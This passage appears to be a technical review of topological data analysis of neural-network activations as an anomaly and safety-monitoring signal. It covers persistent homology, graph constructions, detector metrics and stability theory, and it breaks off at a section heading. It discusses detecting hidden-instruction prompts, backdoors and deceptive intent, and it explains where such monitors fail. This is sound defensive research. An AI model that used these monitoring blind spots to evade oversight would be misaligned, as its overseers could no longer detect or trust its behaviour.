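# Topological data analysis of neural network activations as an anomaly signal

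## Anomaly signals and persistent homology: the basic ideas

Topological data analysis describes the shape of a set of points. It tracks how the points form connected pieces, loops and cavities at different distance scales. Its best-known tool, persistent homology, dates from around 2000 and is used in fields as different as biomedicine and finance. Since 2017, researchers have also applied it to the internals of neural networks, hoping to detect unfamiliar inputs, attacks and tampered models from changes in shape.

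A neural network processes its input layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a simple function to each result. The outputs are the layer's activations for that input. A layer with 512 neurons turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, in effect a point in a 512-dimensional space. The language models examined in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) typically produce 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points, which is the kind of data topological data analysis works on.

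An anomaly signal is a number, computed from such internals, that should rise when something is unlike the normal case. The anomaly is often an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which comes from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a classifier trained only on handwritten digits. It may also be an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often invisibly to a human eye, to make the model err. Or the model itself may be at fault. An attacker who adds doctored examples to the training data can plant a backdoor (also called a trojan), a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

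### Why look inside the network

A classifier's output provides an anomaly signal that takes little computation, but it can be misleading. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and people commonly read the largest of these as the model's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%, so high confidence doesn't guarantee that the input is a digit.

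The same number worked much better for ranking inputs. Real digits mostly received even higher confidence than the noise, so a random digit outranked a random noise image 90% of the time. For small colour photographs against a mixture of scenes and noise, the figure was 96%. Ranking worked less well when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. For a part-of-speech labelling program trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, the figure was 61%, while chance would give 50%.

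There is also a theoretical reason to distrust softmax confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the class scores are linear functions of the input. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The scores then grow linearly at different rates, so the gap between the largest score and the others keeps widening and the softmax confidence approaches 100%. The paper proves this for almost every starting input, under a very mild condition on the weights. No method that uses the output alone can flag such inputs. The activations,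 however, generally keep growing as the input is scaled up, and a distance measured among them would grow too.

However, the theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, and the pixel values of an image have a fixed range. For realistic data, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) attributes the failures less to extrapolation and mainly to overlap, where the network maps OOD inputs and training inputs to the same places in its final layer. Inspecting a network's activations therefore doesn't always help. If two kinds of input have the same activations in a layer, no measurement on that layer, topological or otherwise, can separate them, and a detector has to use another part of the network.

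The best current evidence for looking beyond a network's output comes from *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier, ResNet-50, trained in different ways. Softmax confidence separated OOD images from correctly classified normal images 90.7% of the time, but from misclassified normal images only 67.7% of the time, so it is a poor way to tell unfamiliar images from difficult ones. A detector called GRAM, which uses statistics of the activations from shallow to deep layers, scored 89.7% in both cases, so it outperformed softmax confidence only when the normal images were misclassified. None of the 21 detectors was topological, so the result supports looking inside a network but doesn't favour any particular method.

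Developers already use activations in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes, once a tool for finding what information a layer contains, have become safety monitors that can detect high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent, often earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read the text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, fitted to labelled examples. It is the natural alternative to a topological detector, but it needs examples of the problem it should detect, and these aren't available for problems nobody has encountered yet.

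### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The percentages above are values of the AUC (area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC), which summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 3, and two anomalies score 2.5 and 4. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one anomaly and one normal input, so the AUC is 5/6, about 83%.

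*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best possible anomaly score, in principle, is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the input is under the anomalous source divided by how probable it is under the normal one. No other score catches more anomalies at the same rate of false alarms. But computing the ratio requires knowing the anomalous source, and the builder of a monitor usually doesn't. Every practical anomaly signal therefore relies on a guess about what anomalies will look like. For a topological signal, the guess is that anomalies will change the shape of the activations.

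A monitor with a high AUC can still be useless, because a running system works at one threshold and its operators have to deal with each false alarm. This is why *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, reports FPR95 alongside AUC. FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. If a service handles a million inputs a day, of which 100 are anomalous, a monitor with an FPR95 of 20% catches 95 of the anomalies and raises almost 200,000 false alarms. The same detector usually scores best on both measures, as happened for eight of the nine kinds of anomaly in *OOD-RL-Bench*.

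Some papers treat the normal inputs as the class to be found. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which was an early user of the measure, does this, as does the more recent *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). FPR95 then means the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal when 95% of normal inputs are accepted, which is a different quantity and can have a very different value. Swapping the classes leaves the AUC unchanged.

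### From points to barcodes

The Vietoris–Rips complex of a cloud of points at distance t has an edge between every two points that lie no more than t apart. It also has a filled triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another, a solid tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on for larger groups. Its building blocks (points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra) are called simplices.

Real data seldom has a single correct threshold t, as *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (Datta, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) explains in its introduction to persistent homology, so the method uses all values of t. As t grows from zero, edges and triangles appear and never vanish, so the complexes form a growing sequence called a filtration. In an activation graph, whose nodes are neurons, or an attention graph, whose nodes are the tokens of a text, the threshold can range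 over edge weights instead of distances.

At each stage, homology counts the holes in the complex by dimension. These counts are called Betti numbers, where β₀ is the number of connected pieces, β₁ is the number of independent unfilled loops, and β₂ is the number of hollow cavities, like the inside of a ball. The exact definition of a loop uses arithmetic in which anything that occurs twice cancels. The boundary of an edge is its two endpoints, and the boundary of a triangle is its three edges. A collection of edges is a cycle if its boundary cancels completely, which happens when every point in it is an endpoint of an even number of its edges. A cycle encloses a hole if it is not the boundary of a collection of filled triangles. Two cycles count as the same hole if they differ only by such a boundary.

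Persistent homology tracks these features through the filtration and records the values of t at which each one appears (its birth) and disappears (its death). The difference is the feature's lifetime, or persistence. Connected components are called H0 features, and loops are called H1 features. A barcode shows each feature as a bar running from birth to death, while a persistence diagram shows the same information as points, with birth on one axis and death on the other. Points near the diagonal represent features that disappear soon after they appear, and analysts usually treat them as noise.

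Most work on neural networks stops at H0 and H1 because the full complex on n points has about 2ⁿ simplices, far too many to list even for a thousand activations. Mapper, a different tool, groups the data into overlapping slices, clusters the points in each slice and draws a graph linking clusters that share points. People mostly use the graph to explore the data visually.

### A worked example: the unit square

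Four points sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. At t = 0 the points are four separate pieces, so four H0 bars begin. At t = 1 all four sides appear at once and join the corners into one piece, so three of the bars end. The fourth never ends, because one piece always remains, and analysts leave this infinite bar out of their averages.

The four sides also form a loop. Each corner is an endpoint of exactly two sides, so the corners cancel in the boundary and the loop is a cycle. The diagonals, which are √2 (about 1.41) long, are still missing, so there are no triangles yet and the cycle encloses a hole. At t = √2 both diagonals appear, and with them every triangle. When the boundaries of the two triangles on either side of one diagonal are added, the shared diagonal cancels and the four sides remain. The cycle is now the boundary of a filled region, so the hole is gone. The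 H1 barcode is a single bar from 1 to √2, with a lifetime of about 0.41.

If we add a fifth point at (4,0) as an anomaly, it is three units from the nearest corner, (1,0). It stays disconnected until t = 3, which adds one H0 bar ending at 3. It creates no lasting loop. Its edge to the corner (1,1) closes a cycle at t = √10, about 3.16, but the triangle that fills the cycle appears at the same time.

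| | Square | Square plus the point (4,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Finite H0 deaths | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 3 |
| Mean H0 death | 1 | 1.5 |
| Median H0 death | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of finite H0 lifetimes | 3 | 6 |
| H1 bars | one, from 1 to √2 | one, from 1 to √2 |

The outlier raises the mean by half but doesn't change the median or the loop. Whether a topological detector would detect this point depends entirely on which number its designer takes from the barcode.

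### Comparing barcodes

A monitor has to compare a barcode from live data with one from normal data. The two cannot simply be subtracted, because barcodes can have different numbers of bars and the bars have no natural order. The usual distances instead match dots between the two persistence diagrams. Each dot is paired with a dot in the other diagram or, if none is suitable, with the nearest point on the diagonal, which amounts to treating the feature as noise. The distance between paired points is the larger of their difference in birth and their difference in death. For a dot paired with the diagonal, this is half its lifetime.

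The bottleneck distance is the largest distance between paired points, using the matching that makes this largest distance as small as possible. The Wasserstein distance raises the distance between each pair to a chosen power q, adds the results and takes the q-th root of the total, using the matching that makes the final value smallest. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) defines both formally.

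In the H0 diagrams of the square with and without its outlier, the three bars ending at 1 match exactly. Only the bar ending at 3 is unmatched, and sending it to the diagonal contributes 1.5, so the bottleneck and Wasserstein distances both equal 1.5. The two distances differ when a change is spread over many bars. If the sides of the square without the outlier grow from 1 to 1.1, three H0 deaths move by 0.1 each, so the bottleneck distance is 0.1 and the Wasserstein distance with q = 1 is 0.3. For a cloud of a thousand points that all drifted apart a little, the Wasserstein distance could be very large while the bottleneck distance stayed small. Under either distance, a small movement of the points changes the barcode only a little, a property known as stability.

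Many researchers skip the matching and reduce each barcode to a few summary statistics, such as the mean death, the number of bars or the total of the lifetimes. *A Survey of Topological Machine Learning Methods* lists another simple option, persistent entropy, which measures how evenly the total lifetime is spread over the bars. Fay and colleagues computed 41 such statistics for every barcode. When they compared clean prompts with prompts containing hidden instructions in the language model Mistral 7B, the mean H0 death ranked first at every layer they examined.

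### H0 deaths are the edges of a minimum spanning tree

The finite H0 deaths of a Vietoris–Rips filtration are exactly the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, a concept much older than persistent homology. A spanning tree connects all the points of a cloud by edges without forming a loop. A minimum spanning tree does so with the smallest total length, like the shortest network of cables that links a set of towns.

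*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives a short proof using Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method from 1956 for building the minimum spanning tree. The algorithm goes through all pairs of points from the closest to the farthest apart. If the two points belong to separate groups, it keeps the edge between them and merges the groups. Otherwise it discards the edge. The growing threshold t adds edges in the same order, so at each step the algorithm's groups are the connected pieces of the complex. Filled triangles don't change these pieces, because their corners are already connected. The algorithm therefore keeps an edge exactly when that edge merges two pieces, which ends an H0 bar. With n points, there are n − 1 kept edges and n − 1 finite deaths.

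In the square, Kruskal's algorithm keeps three sides and discards the fourth, which would close the loop. It can keep any three because the sides are equal in length. The edge of length 3 then connects the fifth point. Statisticians know this procedure as single-linkage clustering, and *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) notes that the H0 deaths are the values at which that method merges clusters. Some software indexes the filtration by the radius of a ball around each point instead of the distance between points. This halves every death value, as *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) explains, so raw values from two studies may differ by a factor of two only because they use different conventions.

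The mean H0 death is therefore the total length of the minimum spanning tree divided by n − 1. It measures how far apart neighbouring points lie and contains no information about loops or cavities. It can also change when the shape does not. Doubling every activation, for example, doubles the mean H0 death. For loops, dividing death by birth removes this effect of scale, and the ratio is √2 for a square of any size. H0 bars all begin at zero, so they have no such ratio. The number of points matters as well. Adding a point in the middle of each side of the unit square lowers the mean H0 death from 1 to 0.5, although the outline is still the same square. A fair comparison needs clouds with the same number of points and a check on whether the activations have merely grown.

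A single outlier also affects the mean less as the number of points grows. Among five points, one outlier raised the mean by 50%. In a cloud of 1,001 points with 999 tree edges of length 1 and one of length 3, the mean is 1.002, which is too small an increase to raise an alarm. The mean suits a batch test, which evaluates a group of inputs as a whole, but only if a good part of the group is abnormal.

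A detector for single inputs could use the length of an individual edge instead of the mean. The shortest edge from any point belongs to a minimum spanning tree, so when a new input joins a cloud of normal ones, its distance to the nearest normal input is among the H0 deaths. But that distance can be computed without topology, and it is the simplest case of the nearest-neighbour score, which had an average AUC of 87.9% in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of 21 detectors.

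## How activations are turned into graphs and point clouds

Persistent homology starts from points with distances between them or from a graph with weighted edges. In a neural network, the points can be inputs, neurons or the tokens of a text, and each choice gives a different barcode for the same network. Ballester and colleagues divide the studies that apply homology to network internals into six groups according to what they measure. Two of the groups use only the learned weights, which are the same for every input, so their barcodes can reveal a change in the model but not an unusual input. To judge inputs, researchers have mostly used four constructions based on activations or attention.

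### The activation graph of one input

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, treat the whole network as a graph whose nodes are the neurons, including the input pixels and the output classes. For a given input, the edge from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer has weight |W(i,j)·x(i)|, where x(i) is the activation of neuron i and W(i,j) is the learned weight of the connection. The product W(i,j)·x(i) is neuron i's contribution to the sum that neuron j computes. They take the absolute value because strong suppression matters to the classification as much as strong activation does, while a contribution near zero hardly matters. This discards the sign, so contributions of +5 and −5 to the same neuron, which cancel in the network, appear in the graph as two strong edges.

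The filtration adds edges from strongest to weakest. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 feed neurons a and b. The learned weights are 1 (from 1 to a), −3 (from 1 to b), 0.5 (from 2 to a) and 4 (from 2 to b). If an input gives neuron 1 an activation of 2 and neuron 2 an activation of 1, the edges have weights 2, 6, 0.5 and 4, in the same order. The edge of weight 6 joins 1 to b, the edge of weight 4 attaches neuron 2, and the edge of weight 2 attaches neuron a. All four neurons are now connected, so the last edge, of weight 0.5, only closes a loop.

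In *Topological Uncertainty*, Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021) build a separate graph for each pair of neighbouring layers. All neurons are present from the start, so the H0 deaths are the edge weights of a maximum spanning tree. In the example they are 6, 4 and 2. Two layers with m and n neurons always give m + n − 1 deaths, so two inputs can be compared by the root mean squared difference between their sorted deaths. An input with activations 0 and 1 has the deaths 4, 0.5 and 0, and its distance from the first input is about 2.6. To score a new input, Lacombe and colleagues measure its distance from the average barcode of the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class, then average these distances over the layer pairs.

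In the version by Gebhart and colleagues, a neuron enters the filtration only with its first edge. The example then has a single component, which grows but never merges with another, so its barcode has no finite H0 bars. Two studies can therefore get quite different barcodes from the same edge weights.

An activation graph has a loop when contributions run between the same neurons by more than one route. The shortest loop has four edges, as when neurons 1 and 2 both contribute to a and b. Edges join only neighbouring layers, so the graph has no triangles to fill the loops. Once every edge is present, two fully connected layers of 64 neurons have 63 × 63 = 3,969 loops for any input, and only the weights at which they appear can differ. Both groups use only H0, and Gebhart and colleagues explain that loops are harder to relate to the network's classifications. Ballester and colleagues describe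 a variant by Muller and colleagues (2024) that adds edges between neurons of the same layer if they receive similar contributions from an earlier neuron. These edges create triangles, so loops can be filled and higher-dimensional holes can form.

The construction suits networks in which each layer feeds only the next. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, fit once the analyst writes the filter as a large matrix of mostly zeros. A graph that joins only neighbouring layers leaves out skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers and add them to a later result. An analyst could include skip connections as edges with a fixed weight of 1 in place of W(i,j), but these edges might be much stronger than the learned ones and dominate the spanning tree. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also have skip connections. Their attention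 layers mix tokens in proportions that depend on the input, so no fixed matrix W describes this mixing.

### The cloud of many inputs at one layer

In a cloud of inputs, each point represents one input, and its coordinates are that input's activations in one layer. An edge joins two inputs whose activations lie within the threshold distance. A connected piece is a group of inputs that the layer represents in similar ways. A loop is a ring of inputs, each close to the next, around an empty region. Pictures of an object turning through a full circle could form such a ring. Most loops in real activations have no obvious interpretation, and Fay and colleagues don't try to interpret the ones they find.

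This construction needs only a vector for each input, so it works with any architecture, including networks with skip connections. But the analyst has to choose which vector to use. A language model, for example, produces one for each token of a prompt. Fay and colleagues use the last token's vector because it reflects the whole prompt.

A convolutional layer produces many vectors for each image. *TopoAct* (2019), a tool for exploring activations visually, describes a layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 in which every neuron gives 14 × 14 values, one for each of 196 overlapping patches. If the layer has 512 neurons, joining all the values gives a vector of 100,352 numbers. An analyst can instead treat each patch as a point with 512 coordinates and choose which patches to include. In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown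 and colleagues (2022) variously took one patch at random, all patches, the patch with the longest activation vector, or the patches that lay mostly in the foreground or the background. For persistent homology, they used the longest vector from each of 1,000 images. If the analyst keeps all patches, each image becomes a cloud of 196 points whose shape can be analyzed separately.

The shape of an input cloud also depends on which inputs the analyst includes. Activations from a thousand questions about cooking will probably lie closer together than activations from a thousand questions on mixed subjects, even if all the questions are normal. A reference cloud has to contain a similar mix of subjects to the cloud being tested, or the signal may rise because the subjects differ.

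### The cloud of neurons across two layers

Fay and colleagues also build point clouds in which each point is a neuron. For one prompt, they plot neuron i with its activation in one layer as the x-coordinate and its activation in another layer as the y-coordinate. A model with 4,096 neurons per layer gives 4,096 points in a plane. The two activations are usually similar in neighbouring layers, so the points gather around the diagonal, where the two values are equal. An edge joins two neurons with similar pairs of values. A loop is a ring of neurons around an empty patch of the plane, and it can form when some neurons' activations change enough between the layers to move their points off the diagonal.

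This plot makes sense only if neuron i in one layer corresponds to neuron i in the other. The neurons do correspond in a transformer, because skip connections carry each value forward and every layer adds a correction to it. In an ordinary layered network, neuron numbering is arbitrary, so renumbering one layer would change the plot without changing what the network computes. The neuron cloud therefore suits the architectures that cause problems for the activation graph.

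Fay and colleagues rescale each layer's activations to mean 0 and variance 1 so that growth in their size from layer to layer doesn't count as a change of shape. They also repeat the measurement after shuffling the neuron indices, which preserves the values in each layer but breaks the pairing of neurons between layers. If clean and attacked prompts still differ after shuffling, that difference can't come from the way individual neurons change. With layers ten apart, the shuffled and unshuffled results largely overlapped, which suggests that the construction works only for layers close together.

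To study a whole model, an analyst can also treat its neurons as points. The analyst runs a fixed set of inputs through the network and records each neuron's activation on each input. Ballester and colleagues describe several studies that set the distance between two neurons to 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between their activations. Two neurons are at distance 0 if their activations always rise and fall together or always move in opposite directions, and at distance 1 if they are uncorrelated. An edge joins two neurons that respond to the same inputs, and a loop is a ring of neurons in which each correlates strongly with its neighbours but not with those across the ring. The neurons can come from any layers, so this version doesn't need matching numbering.

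### The attention graph of one text

For each token in a text, a transformer's attention head computes positive weights that add up to one and determine how much the token draws on the others. These weights form a square table called the attention matrix. *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues, 2021) turns each matrix into a graph whose nodes are the tokens. The paper uses the base version of the language model BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each text gives 144 graphs.

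Attention has a direction, since the weight from "love" to "you" can be high when the reverse weight is low. Kushnareva and colleagues remove the direction by joining two tokens if the weight in either direction reaches the threshold. Their example is the sentence "I love you", which has five tokens because BERT adds a marker at each end. In one head, the six edges with a weight of at least 0.2 connect all five tokens and form two loops. As the threshold rises, the weaker edges disappear, both loops break and the graph splits into two pieces, and eventually into five when no edges remain.

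A connected piece is a group of tokens linked by strong attention, and a loop is a ring of such links. The loop counts use only the graph's edges, so three tokens that are all joined to one another form a loop. In a Vietoris–Rips complex, a triangle would fill that loop as soon as it formed, so it would have no lifetime. Kushnareva and colleagues also measure how far each graph is from simple patterns, such as every token attending to the one before it. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022) uses the same three groups of features (counts at fixed thresholds, barcode statistics and distances to patterns) to judge whether sentences are well formed.

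In the language models that power chatbots, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so each pair of tokens has an attention weight in only one direction. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, set the length of an edge to 1 minus its attention weight. To measure how closely a response is connected to its prompt, they set all distances between prompt tokens to zero and add up the H0 lifetimes. The sum is the minimum total edge length needed to connect every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens.

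Suppose the first response token gives a weight of 0.7 to a prompt token, and the second gives 0.6 to the first response token and 0.1 to that prompt token. If all other weights are smaller, the shortest attachment uses edges of length 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.7, or 0.35 per response token. The direct edge from the second response token to the prompt token has length 0.9, which is longer than the path of length 0.7 through the first response token. This cannot happen with true distances. The barcode is still well defined because the filtration only requires a number for each pair, but the guarantees that hold for true distances may not carry over.

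Attention graphs can be built only for models with attention, and they contain only part of what such a model computes. The attention matrix contains how much one token draws on another but not what information passes between them. Text length also matters because each token's weights add up to one, which makes the average weight smaller in a longer text. To account for length, Kushnareva and colleagues cut every text off at 128 tokens, while Bazarova and colleagues divide by the number of response tokens.

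### From a barcode to numbers

Most classifiers need a fixed-length list of numbers, but barcodes vary in length. The simplest solution is to use summary statistics such as the mean or maximum lifetime, the number of bars, and the total persistence (the sum of all finite lifetimes).

Persistent entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the total lifetime that belongs to bar i. The three equal H0 bars of the unit square have an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10. The outlier at (4,0) adds a bar of length 3, so the shares become 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, and the entropy rises to about 1.24. It rises because there are more bars, even though their lifetimes are less equal. Dividing by the largest possible entropy for the number of bars, ln 3 or ln 4, gives 1 for the square and about 0.90 with the outlier, a drop that reflects the less equal lifetimes.

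Fay and colleagues compute 41 statistics. Thirty-five are the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation, median and two quartiles of five quantities: the H0 deaths and the births, deaths, lifetimes and birth-to-death ratios of the H1 features. The other six are the total persistence, number of bars and entropy for H0 and H1. Many of these statistics are correlated, so they discard those whose correlation with a retained one exceeds 0.5. The mean H0 death then represents a large block of related statistics, including some that describe loops, so its importance in a classifier doesn't show whether loops add information.

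A persistence landscape preserves more of the barcode. It replaces each bar from b to d with a tent-shaped function that rises from zero at b to a height of (d − b)/2 in the middle and returns to zero at d:

f(t) = max(0, min(t − b, d − t))

The first landscape function is the height of the tallest tent at each t, the second is the height of the second tallest, and so on. For the square with its outlier, the first function is the tent of the bar from 0 to 3, with a peak of 1.5. The next three are identical tents with peaks of 0.5. Unlike barcodes, landscapes can be added and averaged point by point, and the overall size of a landscape is a single measure of topological complexity.

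To make a persistence image, the analyst starts from the persistence diagram, usually with lifetime in place of death on the vertical axis. The analyst puts a smooth bump over each dot, commonly giving longer-lived features more weight, and adds up the bumps in each cell of a grid. An ordinary image classifier can take the resulting small image as input. The analyst has to choose the width of the bumps and the size of the cells. For the H0 features of a point cloud, which are all born at zero, the image reduces to a single column and contains little more information than a histogram of the deaths.

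### One input, a batch, a checkpoint or a whole model

The activation graph, the neuron cloud and the attention graph each describe one input, so they can be used to test whether that input is anomalous. A cloud of inputs is normally used to test a batch. Testing a training checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, requires the same inputs at every checkpoint, since otherwise a change in the data could look like a change in the model. Testing a whole model requires comparing it with other models. Distances between inputs are convenient for this comparison because they don't depend on how each model's neurons are numbered.

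Scores for single inputs can easily be turned into a batch test. Lacombe and colleagues suggest monitoring a network by comparing the distribution of each day's scores with the usual one. A batch test can't be turned into scores for single inputs, because it may detect a difference far too small to identify any one input as anomalous.

How well a score detects anomalies can depend heavily on whether it is applied to single inputs or to batches, and on what share of each abnormal batch is anomalous. Suppose a score follows a bell curve, and anomalies shift it upward by a tenth of its standard deviation. For single inputs, the AUC is about 53%, barely better than chance. For averages over batches of 1,000 independent inputs, it is about 99% if every input in the abnormal batches is anomalous, but only about 51% if ten of the 1,000 are.

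The unit also determines what counts as a test case. In the main experiment by Fay and colleagues, each case is a barcode of 4,096 prompts that are either all clean or all attacked, and there are 64 cases of each kind for every layer. A classifier's accuracy on these cases is therefore its accuracy on groups of 4,096 prompts. Filling the 64 groups of one kind takes 262,144 prompts, but the whole data set has only about 62,000, so many prompts appear in several groups and the groups aren't independent. When the task is to classify models, each case is an entire trained network, so large samples are hard to obtain.

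### Choices left to the analyst

After choosing a construction, an analyst still has many decisions to make, including how to measure distance. A few neurons with very large values can dominate Euclidean distance. Cosine distance compares only the directions of vectors, so it ignores changes in their length, which might reveal an anomaly. Ballester and colleagues report that Naitzat and colleagues (2020) instead measured distance along a graph linking each point to its nearest neighbours, so that the distance follows bends in the data.

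The analyst also has to choose a sample size. Fay and colleagues found that barcode statistics from a middle layer of Mistral 7B varied less between samples as the samples grew, though going from 1,000 to 1,500 prompts made little further difference. These sample sizes may not suit other models or data.

These choices also make it easy to find a difference by chance. Computing 41 statistics for each of a model's 32 layers gives 1,312 candidate signals, and in a small sample some of them will separate any two groups. Bazarova and colleagues use labelled examples to choose at most ten attention heads, then test those heads on other examples. Any search for the best layer, head or statistic needs different examples for selection and testing.

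| Construction | Usual unit of verdict | Layer | Metric or edge weight | Normalisation | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation graph | One input | Whole network, or each pair of neighbouring layers | Size of weight times activation | Raw values, or distance from the average for the predicted class | One input, plus training inputs for the reference |
| Cloud of inputs | Batch; checkpoint or model if the inputs are fixed | Usually one at a time; also which token or image patch | Euclidean, cosine or distance along a neighbour graph | None, or rescaled activations | Inputs per cloud and number of clouds |
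| Cloud of neurons in two layers | One input | Two layers and the gap between them | Euclidean distance in the plane | Mean 0 and variance 1 in each layer | All neurons of a layer |
| Cloud of neurons by correlation | Whole model | Neurons from any layers | 1 minus the absolute correlation | Already part of the correlation | Number of neurons and of inputs |
| Attention graph | One text | Which layers and heads | Attention weight, or 1 minus it; how to remove direction | Fixed text length, or division by the number of tokens | Tokens in the text |

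## Theory: what the stability theorems guarantee

Researchers often justify topological detectors with a theorem. Fay and colleagues, for example, call persistent homology "provably robust to noise", citing a 2007 stability theorem by Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer. The theorem limits how much a barcode can change when the data change slightly. It is correct, but it guarantees much less about a monitor than the phrase "provably robust to noise" suggests.

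### How far the bars can move

If every edge weight in a graph changes by at most ε, the bottleneck distance between the old and new barcodes is at most ε. Each bar can be matched to a bar in the other barcode whose endpoints differ from its own by at most ε, except that bars with a lifetime of 2ε or less may appear or vanish.

The proof compares an old and a new graph whose edge weights differ by at most ε, using a filtration that adds short edges first. An edge present in one graph at threshold t is present in the other by t + ε, so two points connected in one at t are connected in the other by t + ε. A triangle appears with its longest edge, so its appearance shifts by at most ε too. A hole that lasts longer than 2ε in one complex must therefore also appear in the other. The argument doesn't require the weights to be true distances, so it also covers activation graphs and attention graphs.

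If every point in a cloud moves by at most ε, the distance between two points can change by up to 2ε, because they may move in opposite directions. The endpoints of the bars in a Vietoris–Rips filtration can therefore shift by up to 2ε. *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (2012) proves a general version of this bound, which also applies when the two clouds have different numbers of points. Some other filtrations have no such guarantee. *Delaunay-Rips filtration* (2025) describes one that uses only the edges of a triangulation of the cloud. In it, a loop can abruptly appear or vanish when a point moves slightly across the circle through three others.

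Some numbers calculated from a stable barcode can still change a lot when the points move slightly. The mean H0 death changes by no more than the largest change in any single bar, but the total H0 lifetime of 4,096 points can change by 4,095 times that amount. There is no useful limit on how much the number of loops can change. For example, four points in a rhombus with sides of length 1 have no H1 bar if the short diagonal also has length 1, but they have a bar from 1 to 1.01 if that diagonal grows to 1.01. In a large cloud, a tiny movement could create hundreds of such bars. Fay and colleagues found that the number of H1 bars strongly influenced their classifier.

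### Small noise in many dimensions

The ε in the theorem is the distance a point moves across all coordinates, so small errors in thousands of coordinates add up to a large ε. Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, study a fixed number of points with independent noise of variance ν in each of d coordinates. As d increases, the bottleneck distance between the original and the noisy H0 barcodes grows like √(2νd)/4, or twice that if the threshold is a distance instead of a radius.

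Suppose the unit square lies in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical layer size for the models that Fay and colleagues studied, and every coordinate receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each corner moves by about 6.4, so the theorem allows the bars to move by almost 13. The sides grow to about 9.11 and the diagonals to about 9.16, and each length varies randomly by about 0.1. The gap between sides and diagonals, which gave the loop its lifetime of 0.41, shrinks to 0.05, too small to distinguish from the random variation.

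Hiraoka and colleagues propose projecting the points onto a few main directions of variation and rescaling them. This keeps the error bounded regardless of the number of dimensions, but they also prove that noise largely determines the projected points. Activations of different neurons are usually correlated, unlike the noise in this model, so the effect may be milder in a real network.

### Barcodes of samples

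Most point clouds are samples, because computing the barcode of every available input would take too long. Fay and colleagues justify their subsamples with convergence results. Chazal, Glisse and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis*, compare the barcode of n random points with that of the whole region from which the points come. They prove that the expected bottleneck distance between the two is at most

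C · (ln n / n)^(1/b)

where C doesn't depend on n. The exponent b acts like a dimension. A small ball of radius r around any point of the region must contain at least a share a·r^b of the data, for some constant a. Halving the bound for 4,096 points takes about 19,500 points if b is 2, but about 8 million if b is 10.

This limit also poorly matches how a monitor uses barcodes. The region includes every place where inputs can occur, however rarely, so its barcode stays the same if an unusual kind of input rises from 1% to 50% of the traffic. If the region is connected, all finite H0 bars shrink towards zero as the sample grows. The mean H0 death of 4,096 points therefore measures how densely the sample fills the region, and the convergence theorem doesn't justify treating it as a lasting property of the region's shape.

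*Subsampling Methods for Persistent Homology* (Chazal, Fasy and colleagues, 2014) instead keeps the subsample size m fixed and averages the persistence landscapes of many subsamples. In the simplest case of its theorem, a change in the data moves this average landscape by at most m times the average distance the inputs have to move. If 1% of inputs move by 10 units, the average movement is 0.1, so the average landscape for subsamples of 10 points changes by at most 1. Nine in ten of these subsamples contain none of the moved inputs. Insensitivity to outliers helps when describing normal data, but a monitor may need to detect those outliers.

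### Through the layers of a network

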